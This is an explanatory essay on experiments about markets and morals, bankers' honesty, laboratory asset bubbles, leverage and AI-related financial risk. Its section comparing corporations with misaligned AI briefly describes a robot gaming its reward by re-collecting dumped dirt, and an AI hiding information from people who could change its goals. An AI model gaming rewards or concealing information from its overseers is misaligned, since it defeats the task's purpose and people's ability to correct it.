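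But the people who decided alone had made one decision, while the pairs had bargained for ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. People could give up the donation in return for a share of 20 francs, either in a market or outside one, and either once or ten times. The table shows how many would do so for 10 francs or less.

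| | One decision | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Outside a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| In a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made almost no difference to people who decided once, and over ten rounds the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Repetition made a large difference in both settings.

Part of this comes from the scoring. Like Falk and Szech, the researchers judged each person by the lowest price they accepted in any round, so ten rounds gave people ten chances to accept a low price. Judged by each person's middle price instead, about 57 per cent were willing in both settings, still well above the share for a single decision. Outside the market, about 40 per cent of participants named the same price in every round, and they were no more willing than people who decided only once. Among the others, nine in ten accepted 10 francs or less at least once. Bartling and colleagues suggest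 that having behaved well in one round may make people feel entitled to behave badly in another.

This may be more relevant to a bank than the original result, because employees usually face a temptation repeatedly. A banker who resists it nine days out of ten still opens false accounts.

Later work found a kind of market that does seem to weaken people's scruples. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) had people make trades that cancelled donations for measles vaccines, and compared them with people who made the same number of decisions alone. When each person could trade only one unit per round, 16 per cent attempted trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. The figure was 32 per cent when each could trade three units, and 83 per cent when any one trader could serve the entire market.

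In that last market, holding back achieved nothing, because somebody else would make the trade. Participants still thought the trades were about as wrong as people in the other markets did. The researchers also formed groups of people whose moral views were all close to the average, and these groups traded just as much. So the result did not depend on competitive selection, in which a few ruthless traders take over the market.

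An employee who refuses to cheat may also expect to lose the job to someone who will. The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is weaker in a firm than in the experiment, because a replacement takes time to find and train, and one refusal may encourage others. But if all employees believe the excuse and cheat as a result, it becomes true, since anyone who refuses can be replaced by someone willing.

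### Are bankers less honest at work?

Another possibility is that banking itself teaches people to be dishonest. For *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked roughly half of them seven questions about their jobs, to bring work to mind, and asked the others about things like how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but participants received the money only if their total at least matched that of a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial, which gave them another reason to cheat.

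Nobody could tell who was lying, but an honest group should win about half of its tosses. The bankers who had answered the unrelated questions reported winning 51.6 per cent, which could easily be luck. Those who had answered questions about work reported 58.2 per cent, and Cohn and colleagues estimated that roughly a quarter of this second group had cheated. Similar reminders had no significant effect on 133 people who worked in other industries, or on 222 students who answered questions about banking. The researchers concluded that the culture of banking undermines honesty.

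*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Thinking about work did not significantly change how much they cheated in either region. In the larger sample, there was some cheating whether or not the questions had been about work.

The new study had six times as many bankers, but it differed from the original. The most anyone could win was $140 instead of $200. In the Middle East, the questions about work may not have brought banking to mind. Asked to complete the word "_ _ock", only 2 of the 71 people who had answered those questions wrote "stock", while 47 wrote "clock".

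A more serious weakness is which banks took part. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) reports that the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to participate. Banks with something to hide had good reason to refuse, so the study can't support such a general title. Together, the two experiments probably show that banks differ. Neither reproduced the threat that mattered most at Wells Fargo, since no participant risked being fired for reporting too few wins.

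### Is a corporation a misaligned AI?

Some writers compare corporations to misaligned AI. List says, more neutrally, that a group agent can be seen as a kind of AI that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics.

The resemblance is closest in their goals. Bank staff try to increase the number of accounts per customer because their organisation gives them that goal, and they may pursue it even when it no longer has much to do with good banking. The bankers who moved customers' money into false accounts did this. AI developers face a similar difficulty. A cleaning robot that earns a point for every gram of dirt it picks up could score highly by emptying its bag onto the carpet and picking the dirt up again.

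Large corporations also have resources that few individuals can match, and they can resist correction. The Community Bank's leaders defended their sales model against critics and kept damaging figures from the board. This resembles AI researchers' worry that a capable system might hide information from people who could change its goals, since it would be less likely to achieve those goals if they did. But we can explain what happened at the bank by its leaders' motives, without supposing that the bank itself had a drive to protect its goals. The directors found that Tolstedt disliked hearing bad news, and thought that she and her risk officer probably wanted the freedom to deal with the problem in their own way.

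A corporation is also made of people, who can object, refuse or talk to a journalist. Regional leaders at Wells Fargo argued that the sales goals were too high, and staff complained to the chief executive's office. An AI system, as List points out, may need little or no human participation once it is running, so there may be nobody involved who could object.

Corporations work at human speed too. The gaming at Wells Fargo went on for at least fourteen years, which was far too long but gave outsiders time to discover it. Software can repeat a mistake thousands of times in an hour. A corporation also can't copy itself, because each new branch needs a building and newly trained staff, who will each do the job a little differently. A developer can copy an AI model exactly, including its flaws, onto any suitable computer.

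People can also control corporations through the law, since prosecutors can charge a company and courts can take its money. The government agreed not to prosecute Wells Fargo for three years if the bank cooperated with investigators and met other conditions. An AI system has no money to lose, so the law has to act on the people or companies behind it.

The law does not generally oblige corporations to maximise profit, although the comparison often comes with the claim that it does. The US Supreme Court said in 2014, in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, that corporate law does not require companies to put profit above everything else. American courts usually let directors judge what is good for a company, which gives them room to pay decent wages or to sell honestly. One exception is in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, where directors who sell a company for cash must generally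 seek the best price for its shareholders. Most of the pressure for profit comes from competitors and from shareholders who can replace the directors, and directors are seldom legally required to give in to it.

The analogy between corporations and AI is more useful for explaining how goals go wrong than for predicting how easily people could correct them. Anyone who rewards a person, a firm or a program for raising a number should expect unintended ways of raising it, and should check the results against information that the one being rewarded cannot alter. But courts and regulators have restrained corporations by relying on witnesses inside the company, time to act and assets they could seize, and they might not have these with AI. The misconduct of some corporations also does not show that AI will turn out badly.

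### Who is responsible?

List argues that a corporation or an AI system could itself be responsible for what it does if it meets three conditions. It must be able to judge right from wrong and act on its judgements, have the information it needs to do so or reasonable access to it, and have control over its choices. Wanting something to blame is not enough. A hurricane that destroys a town is not responsible for the damage, even if no person is at fault.

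Wells Fargo seems to have met these conditions. It had publicly committed to starting with what customers needed. Its investigators had known about the cheating for years, and it had the power to abolish the sales goals, which it eventually did. The board's ignorance does not excuse the bank, because the information was within the bank's reach.

Holding the company responsible does not excuse its members. List argues that people can share responsibility if they knowingly and freely carried out the act, authorised it, or designed the organisation that produced it. For years Wells Fargo mainly punished the staff who had opened the accounts. The board dismissed five senior executives only after the scandal broke, and it was more lenient with leaders who had tried in good faith to challenge the goals.

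An AI system could in principle meet the same conditions, but we would need evidence that a particular one does. If it does not, List would allow it to make high-stakes decisions only if its legal representatives took full responsibility for them. Alternatively, strict liability would make owners or operators pay for any harm the system does, even if they were not careless. Either arrangement would need to be backed by money or insurance, because a system that owns nothing cannot pay a fine. List wants to stop companies from using a machine as an accountability sink by handing it a risky decision and then blaming the algorithm.

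## Do greed and fear move market prices?

Apple growers who skip treatment and bank staff who forge accounts are responding to incentives, but markets might also do harm because of traders' feelings. Commentators often say that greed drives share prices up and fear brings them down, and in 2008 the investor Warren Buffett advised people to be "fearful when others are greedy". If the commentators are right, a change of mood among traders could wipe out the savings of people who didn't share that mood.

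An asset's fundamental value is the worth of the future payments it will bring its owner. A bubble is a rise in prices well above that value, usually followed by a crash. Bubbles are hard to identify while they last, because nobody knows what a company will pay its shareholders over the next thirty years. A high price may mean that traders are too optimistic, or that they have good reason to expect large profits. Economists therefore also study bubbles in small experimental markets, where they set the payments themselves.

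### A market with a known value

The usual design comes from *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988). Participants trade shares for 15 or 30 rounds. At the end of each round, every share pays its owner a dividend drawn at random from a list of amounts that all the traders know. These dividends are a share's only source of value.

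In *Bubbling with Excitement*, Andrade, Odean and Lin (2013) used a 15-round version with equally likely dividends of 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, which average 24 cents. In round *r* a share has 16 − *r* dividends still to come, so its fundamental value is 24 × (16 − *r*) cents.

| Round | Fundamental value | Most the share could still pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.60 | $9.00 |
| 2 | $3.36 | $8.40 |
| 8 | $1.92 | $4.80 |
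| 14 | $0.48 | $1.20 |
| 15 | $0.24 | $0.60 |

The share is worth nothing after the last dividend. Traders do not have to calculate its current value, because their screens show it.

Bubbles form anyway. Smith and colleagues saw them in 14 of their 22 experiments. Many others have repeated the design, and *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* covers 33 published articles and 25 working papers. For *Nonspeculative Bubbles Revisited*, Tucker and Xu (2024) ran five ordinary markets of this kind in New Zealand. The average price was above fundamental value in every round. In roughly the last five rounds, it was also higher than the most a share could still pay, so anyone who bought at that price and kept the share was certain to lose money.

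### Exciting films and frightening ones

Breaban and Noussair (2018, *Emotional State and Market Behavior*) used software to read traders' facial expressions and test whether emotion played a part in this. Happier faces went with buying and with prices above fundamental value. Fear went with selling, low prices and falling prices, and a trader whose face showed more fear was more likely to sell within the next five seconds. This fits the popular story, but a trader may look frightened because the price is already falling, or because they have just decided to sell at a loss.

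A better test is to change people's emotions and see whether prices change. Andrade and colleagues did this with 432 people in 48 markets. Before trading, each group watched about five minutes of film, supposedly to fill the time while the experimenter set up the market. The table shows how far prices then rose above fundamental value.

| Film | Markets | Average gap over 15 rounds | Gap in the worst round |
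|---|---|---|---|
| Chase scene | 24 | $2.85 | $5.12 |
| Historical documentary | 8 | $1.66 | $3.15 |
| Horror | 8 | $1.86 | $3.82 |
| Sad drama | 8 | $1.98 | $3.57 |

The average gap was $1.19 larger after the chase scene than after the documentary. In six further markets, some traders had watched a chase and others the documentary. After seeing the same three rounds of trading, those who had watched the chase expected the price to rise by about 19 cents in the next round, while the others expected it to fall by about 4 cents. Andrade and colleagues reached the same conclusion about excitement in the 2016 published version, which reports 55 markets.

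Even if we accept these figures, emotion explains less than half of the bubble. The shares' fundamental value averages $1.92 over the 15 rounds, and people who had just watched a slow documentary still paid nearly double that. The horror film did not hold prices down, but it was a poor test of fear because 30 per cent of its viewers said they had felt excited rather than afraid.

The effect of excitement has since failed to replicate in a much larger test. *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?* (Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 claims from four prominent studies, including this one, in 166 new markets with 1,544 participants. The researchers registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. Only 3 of the 14 results originally reported as statistically significant held up. FORRT's *Bubbling with Excitement*, an entry in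 a public record of replications, quotes their conclusion that the effect of emotion was indistinguishable from zero.

### Do prices cause the feelings?

Noussair, who had worked on the face-reading study, later helped test the direction of cause and effect. In *Emotions and market activity* (Gotsman, Noussair and Qu, 2026), students wore virtual-reality headsets before they traded. Some surfed among tropical islands, some walked a tightrope across a canyon, and the rest sat in a field of flowers. Surfing raised happiness by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and the tightrope raised fear by 0.36.

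The 247 students then traded in 33 separate markets. Each share paid a single dividend of 20, 44, 104 or 200 francs, a laboratory currency worth a third of a cent, so its fundamental value was 92 francs throughout. The average price was 265 francs after surfing, 286 after the tightrope and 298 after the flowers, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. If happiness raised prices and fear lowered them, prices should have been highest after surfing and lowest after the tightrope. All three averages exceeded 200 francs, the most a share could pay.

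Gotsman and colleagues could have missed a sizeable effect, because they ran only eleven markets for each video and prices varied enormously between markets. But their result agrees with the failed replication and with *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026), in which film clips strongly changed how 7,000 people felt but had no detectable effect on the financial risks they took. That study did not involve a market, but it casts doubt on the most obvious way emotion could affect one, by making people bolder or more timid.

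Gotsman and colleagues found that students who had earned more were happier and less afraid afterwards, and they conclude that markets affect emotions and not the reverse. But the link was weak. An extra 1,000 francs, or about $3.30, was associated with a change of only 0.1 to 0.15 points in happiness or fear, and earnings accounted for 2 to 6 per cent of the differences in how students felt.

Fear left over from a tightrope video also differs from the fear of losing money on one's own shares. To study the fear of losing money, the researchers ran a second market in 15 of the sessions. Students who had become more afraid during the first market traded more in the second, and at higher prices. This is a correlation among 112 people, so it is only weak evidence against the popular story.

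People with their savings at stake may react more strongly than students with a few dollars. *Market mood swings* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025) reports that posts on Twitter and the investors' network StockTwits turn sharply negative after large falls in share prices, then recover within a few weeks. The fear follows the fall in these cases, but the researchers think it may then affect trading and share prices. *Social Media Emotions and Market Behavior* (2024) reports modest correlations between more fear in posts before the market opens and lower prices later.

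Bad news overnight could explain that pattern even if emotion had no effect on prices, since it would both frighten investors and give them a reason to value the shares less. Gotsman and colleagues raise the same doubt about studies that found shares do better on sunny days and worse after a national football team loses an important match. People may spend more in good weather or after a win, so an investor could calmly decide to sell after a loss because they expect lower profits.

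So fear may well deepen a fall that has already begun, but there is little evidence that it starts one.

### Greedy traders and smaller bubbles

Excitement and fear are passing states, whereas psychologists measure greed as a trait, a lasting tendency to want more and never be satisfied. A greedy person can trade calmly, and a contented person can get swept up in a rising market, so the experiments with films provide no evidence about greed.

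*A culture of greed* (Hoyer, Zeisberger and colleagues, 2023) tested greed separately by measuring how greedy people were, then filling some markets with greedy traders and others with less greedy ones. The greedy markets had fewer and smaller bubbles. Greedier individuals traded more often, but total trading was no higher in the greedy markets.

This is less odd given that every trade has a seller as well as a buyer, and the desire for more money can motivate either. If somebody offers $4 for a share whose remaining dividends are worth $1.92, a greedy owner should sell. Greedy traders may also work harder to estimate what a share is worth, though this is speculation.

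Researchers can't assign greed to people at random, so the study's two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they knew about finance. Huber and colleagues also failed to replicate earlier findings that traders' gender and self-control affect bubbles, which is a reason to be cautious about any single result on what kind of people inflate them. The study is still evidence against the idea that filling a market with greedy people is enough to produce a bubble, but it doesn't establish that greed prevents bubbles.

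A tendency to speculate seems to matter more. In *Individual speculative behavior and overpricing in experimental asset markets*, Janssen, Füllbrunn and Weitzel (2018) gave people a task that measured how readily they speculated, then grouped them into markets by their results. Groups with a stronger tendency to speculate overpriced the shares more. This difference disappeared when traders could not resell their shares.

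### Resale, confusion and spare cash

In these experiments, bubbles still form after traders are shown a documentary or a field of flowers, so passing moods explain little of the overpricing, and perhaps none.

One cause is the hope of selling to someone else at a higher price. In round 8 of the market in the table, a share's remaining dividends are worth $1.92. But a trader who expects to collect an average dividend of 24 cents and then sell the share for $5 in round 9 has reason to pay up to $5.24. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed a large fund for the financier George Soros, reasoned similarly in December 1999. He thought technology shares had risen too far but kept them because he expected them to rise further. He later said he had misjudged how close the rise was to its end.

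The plan needs a buyer who will overpay. A sensible buyer will pay about 24 cents in round 15. Anyone who foresees this will pay about 48 cents in round 14, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The apple growers' agreement fails for the same reason if they all know which year will be the last. A bubble can survive only if some traders don't follow this reasoning or doubt that the others do.

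Researchers first tried to isolate the effect of speculation by banning resale. Tucker and Xu repeated that experiment in nine markets, where some people received only cash and could only buy, while the others received only shares and could only sell. The bubbles were about as large as before. Buyers paid an average of 631 francs in the first round for shares worth 360, and 44 per cent of all trades were at prices above the most a share could pay out.

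Tucker and Xu still think that speculation matters. They argue that the ban had side effects, since buyers began with no shares and each sale took a share off the market for good. By the last round there was more than four times as much cash per franc of share value as in the other markets. In another experiment they let people resell but taxed the profit at 100 per cent, and the bubbles largely disappeared.

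The tax is good evidence that the hope of resale inflates bubbles, but it doesn't explain why buyers who were banned from reselling also overpaid. A shortage of shares might lead someone to pay more than the average dividends, but only someone who misunderstood what they were buying would pay more than the shares could ever return. So at least some of the overpricing comes from confusion.

The effect of practice fits both explanations. Huber and colleagues confirmed that bubbles shrink as traders gain experience. A second market gives people a chance to learn how the shares lose their value, and to see that others have learned it too, but it is unlikely to make them less greedy. One repetition is not always enough. In the second markets that Gotsman and colleagues ran, students still paid an average of about 266 francs for shares worth 92. (AI traders may go wrong differently, since *LLM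 Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models do not trade like people in a similar market.)

Spare cash lets these mistakes and hopes push prices higher. The nine traders in each of Andrade and colleagues' markets together began with $129.60 in cash, twice the $64.80 value of their 18 shares. By the last round, they would typically have collected another $60 in dividends, while the shares would be worth only $4.32, so their cash would be 44 times the value of their shares. Tucker and Xu cite an estimate from 2001 that each extra dollar of cash per share raises the highest price by a dollar. Gotsman and colleagues gave their students about eight times as much cash as the shares were worth, which may help to explain why prices went so far above the largest possible dividend.

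More cash lets people who already want to buy keep bidding longer, though cash alone gives no one a reason to overpay. Borrowed money has a similar effect, and experimental markets bubble more when traders can borrow.

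## How does borrowed and concentrated money amplify greed and fear?

In laboratory markets, spare cash let traders push prices further above fundamental value. Real investors can borrow that cash, and the loan may lead them to buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, even if they feel neither greedy nor afraid.

### The arithmetic of leverage

Leverage is the ratio of an investor's assets to the investor's own money. Suppose an investor with $100 borrows $900 to buy $1,000 of shares, which is leverage of ten. The lender allows no more, and the investor does not want to give up profit by borrowing less.

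If the shares rise by 5 per cent, they are worth $1,050. The debt is still $900, so the investor's own money has grown to $150 and leverage has dropped to seven. To return to ten, the investor borrows another $450 and buys more shares with it, bringing the total to $1,500. If the shares instead fall by 5 per cent, they are worth $950 and the investor has only $50 left. At leverage of ten, $50 supports $500 of shares, so the investor sells $450.

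Both trades push the price further in the direction it was already moving. Suppose many investors are in the same position and their sales lower the price by another 2 per cent. The remaining $500 of shares is now worth $490, the investor's own money falls to $40, and the investor must sell another $90 of shares, even though nobody has changed their mind about what the shares are worth.

In general, an investor with assets *A* and leverage *L* responds to a price change of *r* by trading *A* × *r* × (*L* − 1). The table applies this formula to $1,000 of shares.

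| Leverage | Investor's own money | Trade after a 5% move | Fall that wipes the investor out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 | 100% |
| 2 | $500 | $50 | 50% |
| 5 | $200 | $200 | 20% |
| 10 | $100 | $450 | 10% |
| 20 | $50 | $950 | 5% |

An investor who has borrowed nothing can keep their shares through a crash. The investor with leverage of ten can lose money even if the price ends where it began. After the 5 per cent rise, this investor holds $1,500 of shares, of which $150 is their own money. If the price then falls back to its starting point, they lose $71 and are left with $79, less than the $100 they started with, because they bought more shares after the price had risen. They must also sell about $643 of shares to bring their leverage back to ten, more than they would have had to sell if the same percentage fall had come before the rise.

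Not everyone tries to keep leverage steady. Homeowners seldom borrow more each time house prices rise, so their leverage falls in a boom. But Adrian and Shin, in *Liquidity and financial cycles*, found that the leverage of financial firms that continually revalue their assets rises in booms and falls in busts. These firms buy and sell even more than they would need to to keep leverage at ten, so the example understates the effect for them.

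Adrian and Shin also found that changes in these firms' balance sheets forecast changes in the VIX, an index of the swings that traders expect in US share prices. Journalists often call the VIX the "fear gauge", but some of what they read as fear may reflect how much financial firms can borrow. The forecast doesn't prove causation, though, because the firms may have changed their balance sheets when they saw trouble coming.

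### Margin calls and missing buyers

The lender in the example kept its terms the same, but lenders often tighten them when prices fall. Brunnermeier and Pedersen modelled the effects of this tightening in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*.

A lender usually advances only part of the price of an asset. The investor supplies the rest, called the margin, and a demand for more of it is a margin call. With a margin of 10 per cent, $100 supports $1,000 of shares. If the lender raises the margin to 20 per cent, the same $100 supports only $500, and the investor must sell half the shares even if their price has not moved. If the price falls at the same time, the two effects multiply. A 5 per cent fall reduces the shares to $950 and the investor's own money to $50, which supports only $250 of shares at the new margin, so the investor must sell $700.

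In normal times, dealers and hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy clients and institutions) buy what investors are in a hurry to sell and resell it later at a small profit. But they borrow too, and the same fall in prices uses up their money. With fewer buyers, each sale lowers the price more. Lenders respond to the wider price swings by raising margins again, which removes still more buyers. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this a liquidity spiral. In their model, a small further loss of funding can also tip a market suddenly from plentiful buyers and low margins to scarce buyers and high ones.

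Margins feed the spiral when lenders can't tell whether a price fell because someone needed cash or because of bad news about the asset. A lender who was sure that the seller only needed cash would expect the price to recover soon. The shares would then be safer security for a loan than before, so the lender could reduce the margin and calm the market.

*When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (Pedersen, 2009) describes a rush of this kind in August 2007. Many funds used similar computer models to buy some shares and bet against others, so that their gains and losses from general market moves would cancel out. When some funds cut their positions, they moved prices against the others, which then cut theirs too. Much of the loss reversed within days, which suggests that the selling, not news about the companies, had caused it.

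According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), hedge funds that reduced their borrowing helped to push up the interest rate on French government bonds, though French politics and public finances also worried investors. This recent case was milder because the rise did not set off a spiral and had a limited effect on other countries' bonds.

### Why professionals may not resist a bubble

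An investor who thinks prices are too high could help bring them down by selling or by betting on a fall. Professional investors have the skill to do this, but they usually manage other people's money and must keep their clients or employers satisfied.

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) how this can lead a manager to ignore their own research. In their model, skilled managers tend to notice the same things about an investment, while unskilled ones see only noise. Employers therefore judge managers partly by whether they agree with others. A loss makes a manager look less incompetent if everyone else made the same investment, because even the skilled managers may have been unlucky.

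Suppose a manager believes there is a 60 per cent chance that a popular share will fall. Being right alone would help the manager's career by 1 unit, being wrong alone would hurt it by 5, and doing what everyone else does would leave it unchanged. The expected value of avoiding the share is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, so the manager buys it. *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison, 1999) found evidence of such pressure. Young fund managers who strayed from the usual investments were more likely to lose their jobs, and young managers strayed less than older ones.

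Investors who bet against a bubble can run out of money before it bursts. Suppose a fund with $100 of clients' money bets against a share that costs $150 and that it correctly values at $100. The price then rises to $180, so the fund has lost $30. The bet is now better, because the price has $80 to fall instead of $50. But the clients see only a 30 per cent loss, and many withdraw. To repay them, the fund must close part of its bet by buying the share, which pushes the price higher still. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained this in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Arbitrage is trade that profits from a wrong price and so helps to correct it. If clients judge a fund by its recent returns, they withdraw their money when it could do most to correct the price.

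Tiger Management, a large American hedge fund, suffered in this way during the technology boom. It avoided technology shares, and its clients withdrew billions of dollars. In March 2000, the month those shares peaked, it announced that it would close.

Other hedge funds did better by buying into the bubble. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found that hedge funds had invested heavily in technology shares. The funds tended to sell individual shares before their prices fell, so they caught much of the rise and avoided much of the decline. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that sophisticated traders quickly correct prices. But the records showed only the shares that the funds owned, not their bets against other shares, so the funds may have been more cautious than they looked.

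Stanley Druckenmiller's decision to keep technology shares he thought were overpriced was therefore not unusual. The hope of resale can motivate professionals, as it did the students who drove up prices.

### When a few investors hold most of the money

Concentrated money can move prices without any borrowing. Suppose 10,000 investors each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell one share. Most of their trades cancel out, and the typical imbalance between buying and selling is about 100 shares (the square root of 10,000), or 1 per cent of the total. If four investors each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell 2,500 shares, the typical imbalance is 5,000 shares, or 50 per cent.

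This overstates the difference between real markets. Small investors often copy one another, so their trades cancel out less than coin tosses would. A large investor can also spread a sale over weeks to avoid driving down the price, unless it has to sell at once, for example after a margin call.

The economist Xavier Gabaix and colleagues proposed in *Institutional Investors and Stock Market Volatility* (2006) that large investors explain why extreme price changes are so common. If price changes followed a bell curve, a change of four standard deviations (a measure of typical size) would be about 700 times rarer than one of two. In real markets, doubling the size of a large change makes it only about eight times rarer.

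They derived the factor of eight from two patterns. A trade's effect on the price grows with the square root of its size, so a price change twice as large needs a trade four times as large. Trades above a given size become rarer in proportion to that size raised to the power 1.5, so trades four times as large are eight times as rare.

In *What Really Causes Large Price Changes?* (2004), Doyne Farmer and colleagues disputed the explanation that large trades cause large price changes. They studied individual orders on the London Stock Exchange and found that large changes usually came when few people were waiting to trade on the other side, even if the orders that set them off were small. A shortage of buyers may therefore matter more than the size of the seller. The two causes can also combine, because a large seller can use up all the available buyers.

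Gabaix and Ralph Koijen's *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021) estimated that a dollar moved into shares raises the total value of all shares by about five dollars. Standard theory predicts hardly any effect, since other investors should sell when prices rise without good reason.

They attribute this to many investors having little freedom to sell. Suppose that all shares belong to funds whose rules require them to keep 80 per cent of their money in shares. Together the funds hold $80 of shares and $20 of bonds, and savers give them another $1 in cash. The funds want to spend 80 cents of it on shares, but no fund wants to sell. The price rises until shares are again 80 per cent of the total. The $21 in bonds and cash is then the other 20 per cent, so the total is $105 and the shares are worth $84. The attempt to buy 80 cents of shares has added $4 to the value of all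 shares.

Real markets include investors with more freedom, so the size of the effect has to be measured. Gabaix and Koijen estimated it from changes in individual large investors' demand that they could not attribute to anything affecting all investors. If some of those changes were responses to news about company profits, the news may have raised prices and the purchases may have done little. Jules van Binsbergen, Benjamin David and Christian Opp raise a broader problem in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* (2025). How investors react to a price change depends on how long they expect it to last, so studies that ignore this can badly misjudge the effect of buying and selling.

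How far a sale moves prices matters a great deal when investors are leveraged. Suppose investors with leverage of ten own 1 per cent of all shares, and prices fall by 0.1 per cent. To return to leverage of ten, they sell 0.9 per cent of their holdings, which is 0.009 per cent of the market. If selling 1 per cent of the market lowers prices by 5 per cent, their sales lower prices by a further 0.045 per cent, which causes more sales, and so on. The total fall is 0.1/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.18 per cent. If selling 1 per cent of the market lowers prices by only 1 per cent, the total fall is about 0.11 per cent. With the larger effect, if these investors owned 2 per cent of all shares, the total fall would be 1 per cent, ten times the initial fall.

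Fan Zhijing (2026), summarizing a Federal Reserve report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, writes that leverage at US hedge funds has reached its highest level since records began in 2013, and that a small number of funds account for much of it.

Investment can also be concentrated in a few companies. By late 2025 the ten largest made up about 40 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, compared with roughly a quarter at the height of the technology boom in 2000. An index fund, which holds shares in proportion to companies' market value, does not have to buy more of a company as its price rises, because the value of the shares it already owns rises with their weight in the index. In that respect it is steadier than an investor with leverage of ten. But its savers may be less protected than they think, since a 30 per cent fall in the shares of those ten companies alone would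 lower the index by about 12 per cent.

### Debt, leases and circular deals in AI

Many of those large companies are building data centres for AI, and by late 2026 central banks on both sides of the Atlantic were warning about it. The European Central Bank (ECB) referred to "extreme market concentration" in American technology and AI companies, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

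The companies at first paid for much of the AI buildout from profits, but they now borrow heavily. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports figures from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, showing that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023. This debt's share of new bonds from financially strong companies outside finance rose from under 6 per cent to about 31 per cent.

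The Bank of England's estimate looks far smaller, but it covers only hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, and leaves out chip makers and other data-centre operators. The Bank expected hyperscalers' bonds for AI to exceed $305 billion in 2026, or about 8 per cent of borrowing by financially strong companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

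Seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) have also made more than $3 trillion of promises that do not count as debt. Over $1 trillion of this is rent on leases that have not yet started. The rest is contracts to pay for things whether or not the companies use them, and guarantees to cover the shortfall if equipment loses too much value. A developer can use a lease signed by a financially strong company to borrow for a data centre, and sell the riskiest part of the loan to life insurers and funds. The $3 trillion is the most the companies could have to pay, spread over many years, so it isn't comparable with $3 trillion of debt.

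Some suppliers also finance their own customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on that maker's chips. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, the chip maker reports an extra $6 billion of profit. Investors who value the chip maker at 20 times its yearly profit, and expect the sales to continue, add $120 billion to its market value. No money has come from outside the two companies. If the AI company finds enough paying users, the chip maker will own part of a valuable business. Otherwise, it will have given away the chips, its investment will be worthless, and the expected sales will not happen.

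Such deals are an old way to help a customer start a business and aren't fraudulent in themselves, but their scale is new. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, report that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 of them made since 2023. Together they involved about $300 billion of investment and $650 billion of debt, in return for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. The ECB warns in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing makes real demand hard to judge.

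Losses could spread widely. Large American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private lenders and the utilities that supply them, though much of this is to businesses that could survive a slump in AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that it is "hard to know where risk resides". That uncertainty can make a sell-off worse, because lenders who do not know which borrowers are in trouble have a reason to demand more collateral from all of them, as in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model.

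The ECB, however, does not consider euro area banks heavily exposed to a fall in AI shares, although they could suffer through their links with funds and insurers. The Bank of England found that investors had repeatedly changed their expectations of AI profits during 2026 without serious damage to the British financial system.

### Is it a bubble?

Whether AI shares are in a bubble depends on what the companies will eventually pay their owners. If a share will pay $1 next year and its payments then grow forever at a rate *g*, an investor who wants a return of 8 per cent should pay 1/(0.08 − *g*) dollars for it. That is $33 if payments grow by 5 per cent a year and $25 if they grow by 4 per cent, so two careful people whose forecasts differ by one percentage point will differ by a quarter on what the share is worth. A one-point rise in the return that investors want has the same effect as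 a one-point fall in growth, so the recent rise in interest rates matters too.

One argument against a bubble is that the companies at the centre of the boom already earn a great deal, whereas many companies in the technology boom of the 1990s had no profits. Vamvakidis and Wu describe the current companies' earnings growth as exceptional. Fan reports that American share prices fell relative to expected profits over the past year because profit forecasts rose. Strong cash flow also reduced how much the largest data-centre companies needed to borrow, at least until 2026.

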